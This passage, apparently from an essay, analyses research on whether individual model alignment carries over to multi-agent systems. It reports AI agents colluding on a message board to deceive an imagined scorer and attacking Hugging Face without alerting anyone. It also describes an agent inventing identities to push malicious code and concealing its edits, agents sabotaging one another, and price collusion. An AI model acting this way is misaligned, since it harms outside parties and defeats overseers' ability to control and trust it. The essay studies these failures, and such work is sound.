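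*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues instead that how the agents interact matters most, and that aligning the components can't make the whole safe. Its evidence is that changing the order in which agents spoke greatly changed the outcome, even though every agent had the same ethical instructions. This supports testing complete systems, but the results with Opus 4.5 make it hard to believe that the component model's alignment matters so little.

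The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested had little or no gap, but the reasons are not very reassuring. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as low on ethics as organizations did, so scores had less room to fall. Teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format and did worse on business than single agents. Because OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also built a rubric from OpenAI's own published specification. That rubric also showed gaps in only some tasks.

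*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that studies of this kind don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Single Opus 4.1 agents that engaged with a task about marketing painkillers averaged 5.16 out of 7, so they had some weaknesses before they joined a team. The experiments therefore can't show how a team of flawless agents would behave, but they do show that a model can look much better alone than in a group. Developers need to know this when deciding whether to rely on single-agent tests.

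### Harmless parts of a harmful job

Nobody in these experiments divided the work to get around refusals, but Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that this is possible. People can complete harmful tasks by splitting them into parts, many of which look harmless, and giving each part to a suitable model.

A model can base a refusal only on what it knows about the request. If one part of a harmful task is harmless by itself, a well-aligned model should do it, and refusing would also turn away many honest users. The harm arises when a person or program combines the results, as in the earlier example of the loan offers to bereaved people. Combining them may not require a model, so there may be no step at which a refusal could prevent the harm.

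Training a stronger disposition therefore helps less here than it does with best-of-n sampling, because the model is, and should be, unlikely to refuse a harmless part. Having many steps also doesn't give the model more chances to stop the project, though it did when every step looked objectionable.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formalizes this point with an example in which one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden capability requires both, so the agents can reach it only together. The example has only three capabilities and is meant to prove that checking each component can't guarantee the safety of the combination. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly constructs two agents that never run a dangerous program alone but do run one together. Such proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't establish how often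 real teams fail, which depends on the tasks and on what each agent can see.

### Instances with different orders

Copies of a model can also work for different people. *Worse Together* (2026) warns that giving each user a separate agent can by itself create coordination problems. Anthropic tested an extreme case with three instances of the same model on a shared server. Each had instructions to convert a program into a different language and, at first, no information about the others.

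Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down one another's work. An assistant would probably call this unacceptable if a user described it in a chat, but each agent believed the others were interfering with its legitimate job.

How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs reached a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide.

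But cooperation among agents can harm everyone else. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they could talk in private. When they could not communicate directly, they still used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Copies of a model can coordinate more easily without an explicit agreement because they have similar habits. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that misconduct spread through the swarm that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face because agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to join in.

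### Groups that behaved better

Some studies found that groups did better than individuals. *CuriousTogether* (2026) gave agents difficult questions about whether an action or excuse was acceptable. Single agents tended to accept them, especially on questions about duties, and groups gave more correct answers overall. Groups were better at noticing invalid excuses, such as taking the dog to the groomer today instead of tomorrow, but they sometimes rejected excuses that were clearly reasonable.

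*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found a shift in the other direction. All six models judged it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others after discussing moral dilemmas in groups of two or three than when they answered alone. This suggests that a test of one model's moral judgements may not predict what several copies will decide together. The result is not by itself evidence of misalignment, because many philosophers would defend the groups' answers.

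In both studies, the agents judged a question that all of them could see, whereas the teams that built the news and sepsis programs divided the work. A group may therefore be good at spotting a bad excuse and still build a harmful product, because no member judges the whole product. The improvement in *CuriousTogether* also came partly from voting, which gives a dissenting agent some influence on the result. The consulting organizations had no vote, and the communications director could write the proposal without the objectors.

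Shen and colleagues' organizations did not always behave badly. In the bank and sepsis tasks, some runs combined a high ethics score with a moderate business score, which they say might be desirable in practice. Teams explored a wider range of solutions than single agents, including some good compromises. Whether a customer gets one of these compromises depends on how they choose among the runs.

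The clearest evidence that a team can stay aligned comes from agents trained to work together. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one agent answers users, another gives it feedback, and both receive rewards for the same final outcome. Joint training reduced both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. Because the training covered the agents' interaction, the result doesn't show that separately trained agents would do as well. The feedback agent also learned to work with just one partner, and the researchers leave training one that could help other agents to future work.

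*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that exchange learned internal signals instead of text. The agents' own weights stayed fixed, and only the links between them were trained. Training the links on harmless tasks changed how the agents responded to harmful requests, and further training with a safety objective reduced the harmful responses.

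## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show?

In the experiments on teams, researchers assigned the roles and decided how the agents could communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another formed a team on their own and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, an agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. No one had asked for either attack. The question is how much of this behavior came from the models' trained dispositions and how much from the systems around them.

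METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the first incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

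### How isolated agents formed a team

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, the flag, as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness gave them no way in. On July 8, one of these agents noticed that others were using the same service to install software, and it left a request for help there. Other agents replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

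According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more inclined to attack. If OpenAI had launched 19 times as many agents with the internal model as with Sol, the two models would have been equally likely to join the attack.

As far as METR could tell, neither model was "helpful-only" (trained to help without refusing), and OpenAI had not built the internal model to misbehave. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review systems that OpenAI uses in its products. METR thinks the cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how Sol behaves as a product, though it is better evidence of what these models do when little except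 their training restrains them.

### An imaginary scorer

Within hours, the agents had found ways to produce their flags without using the specified weakness. But some had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the weakness. These agents began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and thought data on Hugging Face might show how it worked.

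METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
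| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In a further classification, about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two motives are hard to separate because the record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

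The labels are also uncertain because METR had no time to check them in detail and relied on Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had got the flag, though they thought it might. They could have passed by submitting the flag they had, and attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. In the loops that rewrote prompts and code, an evaluator kept whatever scored well, but no evaluator was rewarding these agents for the attack. They acted on a guess about what a scorer would reward. A model that works this hard to satisfy a scorer it has never seen probably learned to do so in training.

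The message board contributed by spreading the mistaken belief. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget, and warned it that the scorer was strict. If it had worked alone, the newcomer might have submitted the flag and stopped.

### Tasks with no solution

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. OpenAI reports that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

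This comparison nearly holds the models fixed while changing the task. It suggests that the models' dispositions led to this behaviour mainly when the agents could not succeed honestly. Some of the difference may only reflect how long the agents spent looking around, since an agent that solves its task has no reason to keep looking and find the board.

The agents that drove the incident also did an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and some ran for days. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put in more effort. A safety test that used only single answers or short, solvable tasks would probably have missed this behavior.

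### The agents that held back

About 500 of the agents that used the board did not take part in the attack, but few of them can have refused, because many were not active at the time. The 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack give a better figure. More than 90% of them quickly joined, so at most 53 did not.

METR found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, but it describes only one that declined to take part at all. That agent noticed that another was probably uploading malicious datasets, and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. A different agent gained the ability to restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do so because of the ethical risks, but continued with the rest of the attack.

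One objection did change what the group did. An agent that had found login details for an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The first agent obeyed, whereas the consulting teams had mostly ignored objections. The vetoing agent appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the attack possible, so it could evidently object to manipulating a person while helping to break into a company's servers.

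More often, an agent raised an ethical concern and carried on. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Both reasons came from the situation, but the model's training affects whether an agent accepts such reasons.

None of the agents alerted a person. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as the authority. If training had given these models a habit of reporting misconduct, it was too weak to have any effect here.

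### What the message board added

The board made rare discoveries available to all the agents. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents does so is about 86%. The others then only have to find it.

The attack spread in a similar way. One agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed the method on the board, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents passed on the rare answer themselves, whereas best-of-n sampling needs an evaluator to pick it out.

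The board also let agents run experiments that a single agent could not have done. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it normally can't watch the scorer run. With the board, it could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and others pressured them to go ahead.

The group as a whole behaved as if its objective were to find a general way to fool the scorer, even at the expense of some members' tasks. But the sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many volunteers had little budget left or believed they were bound to fail anyway, having already seen their flag. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer in this way abandoned its own attempt because it did not want to endanger its score.

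A few coordinators had considerable influence. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with that agent. According to OpenAI, when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they accepted instructions from unfamiliar agents.

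METR could not determine how much of the agents' cooperation helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Early on July 12, a large fraction of them stopped running at the same time, for unknown reasons. All eleven main coordinators had also stopped by then, and the attack died down. The loss of the coordinators may have caused this, but the group had also lost many other members and had found little of use on Hugging Face.

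### A habit that survived a wipe

The first signs of this behaviour appeared in training, before there was a message board. OpenAI reports that on May 8 an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed online files it could not open, and tried unsuccessfully to break through the restriction. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Neither task called for hacking, so the instructions in ExploitGym can't fully explain the behaviour. The first case also shows that an agent could try to get past a restriction without encouragement from a group.

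More agents began leaving notes. In early July, their activity overloaded the software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Agents started two new boards the day after testing resumed, and the agent that founded the main one had no information about the other. If the old messages had been causing the behaviour, it should have stopped, so this is good evidence that the habit was in the model's weights and not only in notes outside it. But the shared service and the impossible tasks were still there, and they could have led a model without the habit to do the same.

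OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training. It trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes this behaviour generalised to agents that had no tools for doing so. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code also became more common, and training then reinforced them.

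If OpenAI is right, training still shaped how these agents behaved. It had made them persistent, cooperative and sensitive to how they would be scored, and those dispositions led to an attack in a setting that OpenAI had not foreseen. None of these dispositions looks like an intention to harm Hugging Face. The same persistence would be useful to a customer with a difficult but legitimate task.

The case also complicates the premise that training scores the model's own outputs, which is the first step of the worry about composite systems. Agents had access to an unauthorised message board and the internet while the internal model was in training, so some rewarded answers may have depended on other agents' work. If so, training was partly scoring a composite system that OpenAI had not meant to build. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation rests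 on OpenAI's own analysis.

### The same test with different models

Giving different models the same test is a more direct way to look for differences in disposition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026, when it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the developers' cyber safeguards were off, as in OpenAI's tests, but that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations:

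| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

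The totals of 17 actions for Mythos 5 and 2 for Sol exaggerate the difference between the models, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It is fairer to compare the share of runs in which each model acted this way, which was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. If both models had the same tendency and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

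The runs were not entirely independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs became connected through a service outside the scaffold. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have influenced one another, so the gap is weaker evidence than one would infer from the 2%.

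The setting also contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. If Mythos 5 had disproportionately many of these runs, part of the gap would be due to the prompts. The faulty prompts can't explain all of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

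AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or attacks over the open internet, and it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI remains unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Deceiving people shows less about an agent's dispositions if the agent believes they are simulated for a hacking exercise than if it knows they are real.

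### What a rerun could settle

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, the investigations would examine whether specific training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies addressed the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

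Neither incident can show how common this behaviour is. Both came to light because something went wrong, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar cases it may have missed. The agents in both incidents had also been told to hack something, which may make a model more likely to treat other forms of hacking as acceptable than it would be in office work.

No one has repeated either incident with the same model in a different scaffold. For the Hugging Face attack, researchers could give the internal model the same impossible tasks with no way to contact other agents, with an empty message board, and with a board where an attack was already under way. If lone agents attacked outside systems about as often as connected ones, the board would have extended what the agents could do without making them more inclined to attack. If lone agents almost never attacked, the connection between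 agents would matter much more than their stated motives suggest. Researchers could then put other models on the same boards to see how much depended on the internal model's training.

METR could not run such tests because it had no access to the internal model. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model, and told METR that OpenAI's researchers can't use it either.

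## Can a system be built so that its parts' alignment carries over?

OpenAI never meant to connect the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had designed them to behave well as a group. Other researchers have tried to design composite systems that keep the good dispositions of their parts. The oldest detailed proposal is Paul Christiano's capability amplification, which he developed between 2016 and 2018, before language-model agents existed.

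### Amplification step by step

People can't judge some tasks, such as setting economic policy, well enough to supply a good training signal. A developer could reward something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but an AI might then learn to manipulate users. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose that a person (H) work with copies of the model being trained (X).

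1. H breaks a hard question into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to give that final answer by itself.
5. The improved X replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

Amplification is the work that H and the copies do together, and distillation is the training that follows. X answers randomly at first, so the first round of training can teach it only what H can do alone. If H asks ten subquestions each time and X learns perfectly, the next version matches a team of 11 people, and the one after that a team of 111. After seven rounds, X matches a team of more than a million.

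AlphaGo Zero also trained its network to match the results of a stronger system built around it. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no outside score. What counts as a good answer depends on how H divides the question and combines the answers, so H's values are supposed to shape the result in every round.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a table sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the model has to work out where a number ends up after the table is applied up to 64 times. A simple program stood in for H. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

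The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without an outside score. It can't show whether values survive, because looking up numbers in a table involves no values. Christiano and colleagues also point out that it doesn't show whether people can divide real problems in this way.

### A bureaucracy that nobody understands

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. He imagines many good people passing slips of paper around according to fixed rules, together carrying out a computer program that none of them understands. Their goodness has no effect on what the program does. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to break them.

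Yudkowsky's example is a team of people who each work for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how they could invent an optimization method that requires advanced calculus. They might blindly carry out the steps of a smarter program, or they might set up a search for whatever wins their approval. He expects a search much smarter than its judges to find ways to manipulate them.

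In replies that appear alongside Yudkowsky's objections, Christiano agrees that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but he argues that particular optimization pressures within the system cause misalignment. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He concedes that the method has failed if the agents set up a harmful search. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts without such a search, and he would like to settle it by experiment.

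One commenter objected that there is always pressure towards misalignment, since even an employer and an employee have different interests. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove this pressure but did not claim to have done so. He listed three sources: the optimization people do to stay competitive, selection among the ideas that spread through a group, and harmful aims that arise in its members in some situations.

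Another commenter thought that much depends on how long each member works. Scientists with a week each could learn what earlier ones had found and add to it. With only ten minutes each, they could not, and the real reasoning would take place across a web of messages that no member understood. Someone replied that the group could still catch a harmful line of reasoning if checking it can also be divided into easier parts.

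### Whether small errors grow

Yudkowsky thinks that exact copies of a trustworthy person would avoid many dangers, because they would have only that person's properties, but he doubts that anyone could make them. A Go program that imitates one master perfectly is harder to build than one that beats that master. Similarly, an AI that could imitate a person exactly would probably be more capable than the person, and its developers would already need some way to trust it.

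An inexact copy could also have harmful properties that no one can detect, even if people can't tell it from the original. Similarly, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send signals to mobile phones.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation isn't realistic. He planned to have a smarter overseer, itself built by amplification, inspect the weaker model's reasoning, and to look for situations where the model would behave worst. He hoped that errors in copying would then make the model less competent but not harmful.

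How fast errors grow depends partly on what H can catch. Suppose each member of the team has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error, and one bad subanswer always spoils the final answer. A team of 111 then fails 1 − 0.999^111, or about 10.5%, of the time, and a team of 1,111 fails 67% of the time. Now suppose every member can spot a single bad subanswer among ten and is misled only when at least two are bad. There are 45 possible pairs, so if the failure rate in one round is e, the rate in the next is about

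0.001 + 45e².

It stays near 0.1% no matter how many rounds follow.

The second calculation assumes that errors are independent and visible. But ten copies of one model may all be wrong together, and Yudkowsky worries most about errors that a capable system has disguised.

### What later teams reveal about the assumptions

The experiments on teams of language models are relevant to some of amplification's assumptions, though they did not test amplification itself. One assumption is that agents can be combined without adding harmful pressures. In the consulting teams, agents added such a pressure by leaving objectors off their emails. The spread of the Hugging Face attack across the message board looks like the second pressure on Christiano's list.

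The news program that promoted false articles fits Yudkowsky's argument if its coder misunderstood what the ranking was for. But the sepsis teams did much better when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, which was small enough for one agent to understand. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems too complex for any member to understand, and the systems in those experiments were not that complex.

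They reveal even less about distillation, since no one trained a new model on a team's answers and then built another team from it.

### A harmless model in a dangerous system

Yudkowsky starts with parts that have good values. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a hypothetical component with no goals. It is a text predictor that has no memory between calls and can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds.

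In the story, a user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. The model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

The user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if he did. It might crash, or order far too many paperclips. But one call to the model might return an answer that identifies the attempts as poorly coordinated and includes a better version. Later versions add error handling and a shared database, spread to other computers, and shut down competing versions. None of this was ever the model's goal, and each call only gave a good answer to its prompt. In the title's metaphor, the danger is in the very effective answers, and agents are how they do damage.

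One commenter on Veedrac's essay objected that planning can't be separated from agency, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does choose each step as it goes, but that suggesting a good next action is different from taking it, which the scaffold does. Another commenter objected that most highly optimized results are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac answered that such a result is safe only because the task leaves little room for anything else.

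The story is a thought experiment. Its most important step, in which short calls build a well-organised system, assumes a very capable model with no trained refusals. The story shows that it may not be enough for a component to lack bad goals, but it doesn't show that good dispositions would fail. A model trained to refuse to take over other people's computers would have a chance to refuse in every branch, though that might not stop the system because, as Veedrac notes, only one branch has to survive.

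### Goals written in plain language

Other writers think scaffolds make alignment easier. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, discuss systems that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as readable text. They argue that such systems reduce three difficulties:

- **Reward misspecification**, in which the developer's formula fails to capture what people want. A firm could write "increase profits without misleading customers" instead of turning this into a formula.
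- **Goal misgeneralization**, in which a model learns a goal in training that matches the intended one only in familiar situations. A language agent can read its goal from its instructions, so it doesn't have to infer it from rewards.
- **Uninterpretability**, in which people can't tell why a system acts as it does. They can read a language agent's plans.

People can also predict such an agent's behavior much as they would predict a person's, from what it appears to want and believe. In the published article, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments don't require the agent to have real beliefs or desires, as long as it behaves as though it has them. They think the rise of language agents should lower estimates of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe about tenfold.

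That seems too optimistic for the systems of 2026. The written goal is only one influence on what an agent does. Developers now also train models with rewards on long tasks, which can give them other tendencies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no instructions to deceive a scorer. An outer loop can also override the written goal, as when the firm's instructions require honesty but its profit formula favours hidden fees.

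In the Hugging Face case, readable text let METR reconstruct much of what the agents were trying to do, but it did not prevent the attack. For readable text to prevent harm, it has to reflect the reasons for the system's actions, and someone has to read it in time and be able to stop the system.

A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper pointed out that Christiano had worried about attacks on the model inside an amplified system, and that his remedies required a lot of resources. The commenter saw no similar discussion of language agents and asked whether careful versions of them would be too slow to compete.

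The philosopher Yum objected that an AI that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to use, so the strategy could make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that his and Goldstein's claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. The same distinction applies to the firm, since an assistant that follows written instructions perfectly does not protect customers if the firm instructs it to mislead them.

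### Searching for a safer scaffold

If an automatic search can find a scaffold that weakens refusals, it may also be able to find one that strengthens them. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) tested this with an evolutionary search that scores scaffolds for both capability and safety.

The search began with seven hand-designed scaffolds, including step-by-step reasoning, debate between agents, and assigned roles. In each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new ones as Python programs by changing an existing scaffold or combining two. The search grouped scaffolds with similar code so that one successful design would not crowd out the others. Within each group, it kept the scaffolds on the Pareto front, meaning that any other scaffold in the group that did better on one score did worse on the other. Claude then used these to write the next round of scaffolds.

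Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 rounds with each of three capability tests: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The safety test, SaladData, consists of harmful questions reworded to get past refusals. A language model judged the answers using yes-or-no questions based on Claude's constitution. Rosser and Foerster also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA. For each search, the table compares their chosen scaffold's score on each test with the best score from a hand-designed scaffold.

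| Capability test in the search | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0% → 62.0% | 40.8% → 86.0% | 87.2% → 83.6% |
| MMLU | 81.6% → 84.0% | 40.8% → 84.4% | 87.2% → 76.0% |
| GPQA | 32.4% → 36.8% | 40.8% → 49.2% | 87.2% → 86.8% |

They report an average safety uplift of 79.4%, which is the mean of three relative gains of about 111%, 107% and 21%. In percentage points, the average gain is about 32.

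The abstract also states that the search maintained or improved capability, but this depends on which scaffolds are compared. The chosen DROP scaffold more than doubled the best hand-designed safety score, but its capability score was 16 points below the best and lower than six of the seven original scaffolds' scores. The largest capability gain, 21% on GPQA, came from a scaffold that was not chosen and scored only 57.6% for helpfulness. The MMLU search is the strongest case of improving both safety and capability, though helpfulness fell by about 11 points.

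Rosser and Foerster also found that, with safety added to the score, scaffolds could inflate their safety results by giving a stock refusal to any question outside their domain. One scaffold reached 95.2% on the safety test but only 49.6% on the helpfulness test. Rosser and Foerster caught the problem with the helpfulness test, which was not part of the score, and excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best ones. The prompts may have encouraged these refusals, because one suggested change was to return a default answer when the system detects harmful patterns.

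### Searches that left safety out

Rosser and Foerster also ran the search for capability alone, which is closer to what a firm might do. The three best scaffolds scored between 39% and 58% for safety, compared with 18% to 56% for three hand-designed ones. Leaving safety out of the search had no clear effect on the scaffolds' safety. The AFlow search had greatly reduced refusals, but it optimized for programming and was tested on harmful programming requests. The questions in SaladData have much less in common with the reading comprehension or science problems that Rosser and Foerster's search optimized for, which may be why it did less damage.

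In another run, the search rewarded harmful answers along with capability on DROP. After ten rounds, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time. Rosser and Foerster conclude that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's defences than to strengthen them. But the original step-by-step scaffold already gave unsafe answers 76.8% of the time, and both figures have a margin of error of 4.8 points. The most capable scaffold from the same run gave unsafe answers only 26% of the time, less often than any hand-designed scaffold.

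The safety measurements also have an unexplained inconsistency. The harm test uses the same questions as the safety test with the scoring reversed, so a scaffold's two scores should add up to about 100%. For six of the original scaffolds, the total is between 92% and 106%. The scaffold that assigns roles scored 18.0% and 46.4%, a total of only 64.4%. The gain from about 41% to 85% is too large to dismiss because of this inconsistency, but a difference of five points means little.

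### Will a safer scaffold help other models?

A scaffold can also score well because it fits the tasks used in the search. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compares two ways of evolving a scaffold for writing code that is both functional and secure. When the search rewrote the whole scaffold at once, the winning version became too specialised to the search tasks. Its combined score was 35.0, below the original scaffold's 43.3, so a developer who looked only at the search score would have released a worse scaffold. Versions whose parts evolved separately reached 58.3 and also did better on unfamiliar tasks.

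*SHE* (2026) uses just 15 tasks to evolve a safety layer around an agent, then tests the layer on a different benchmark and with other models. This design is useful because customers will combine scaffolds and models in ways that no single developer has tested.

How much a safer scaffold can achieve depends partly on how much the component model matters. *OpenART* (2026) attacked 75 combinations of models and agent scaffolds and measured how often the attacks succeeded. Differences between models accounted for 73.6% of the variation, and differences between scaffolds for 25.2%. Only about 1% came from particular pairings, which suggests a scaffold that is safer with one model will usually be safer with another. But the scaffolds' rankings agreed only moderately from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.65.

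These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. Gringras cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model. *OpenART* measures resistance to attackers, so its figures may not apply to a team that causes harm while doing ordinary work.

### Training the whole system

A developer can also train the model on what the composite system does, so that training covers the system's results. Amplification was an early plan to do this. Whether this training helps depends on what the composite system is already optimizing.

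Suppose the firm with the business plans trains the assistant to imitate the winning plans, about 86% of which hide a fee. If the assistant learns perfectly, about 86% of its first drafts will hide one too, even when nobody selects among them. Training has covered the composite system, but it has also trained the profit formula's objective into the model.

Christiano's method is meant to avoid this by training the model on answers that H has put together, with no outside score to maximize. But Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications to instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximize it. This brings back the problem of the Rubik's Cube program, since a reward for good answers may not reveal what else the model has learned to do.

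Researchers have begun to train agents together for safety, as in *The Alignment Waltz*. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) cites AdvEvo-MARL, which aims to build safety into the agents themselves by training them against evolving attacks. But training on teamwork can extend a disposition to settings where nobody wants it, as OpenAI believes happened with the message board.

Shared rewards can also reinforce bad behavior, because in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a high score makes everything the agents did in that run more likely. If the consulting teams had trained on business scores, the training would have reinforced the decision to leave an objector off an email whenever the resulting proposal scored well. Preventing this would require scoring how the team reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

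Even a good score covers only the scaffolds used in training, so it doesn't guarantee that the disposition will hold up under a customer's own scaffold and private formula.

Distillation also makes the system harder to inspect. While H and the copies of X work together, people can read the subquestions and see which answer led to which conclusion. The distilled model answers directly, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it may use a completely different method. Answering directly is faster and takes less compute, but it removes the readable plans on which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base much of their optimism.
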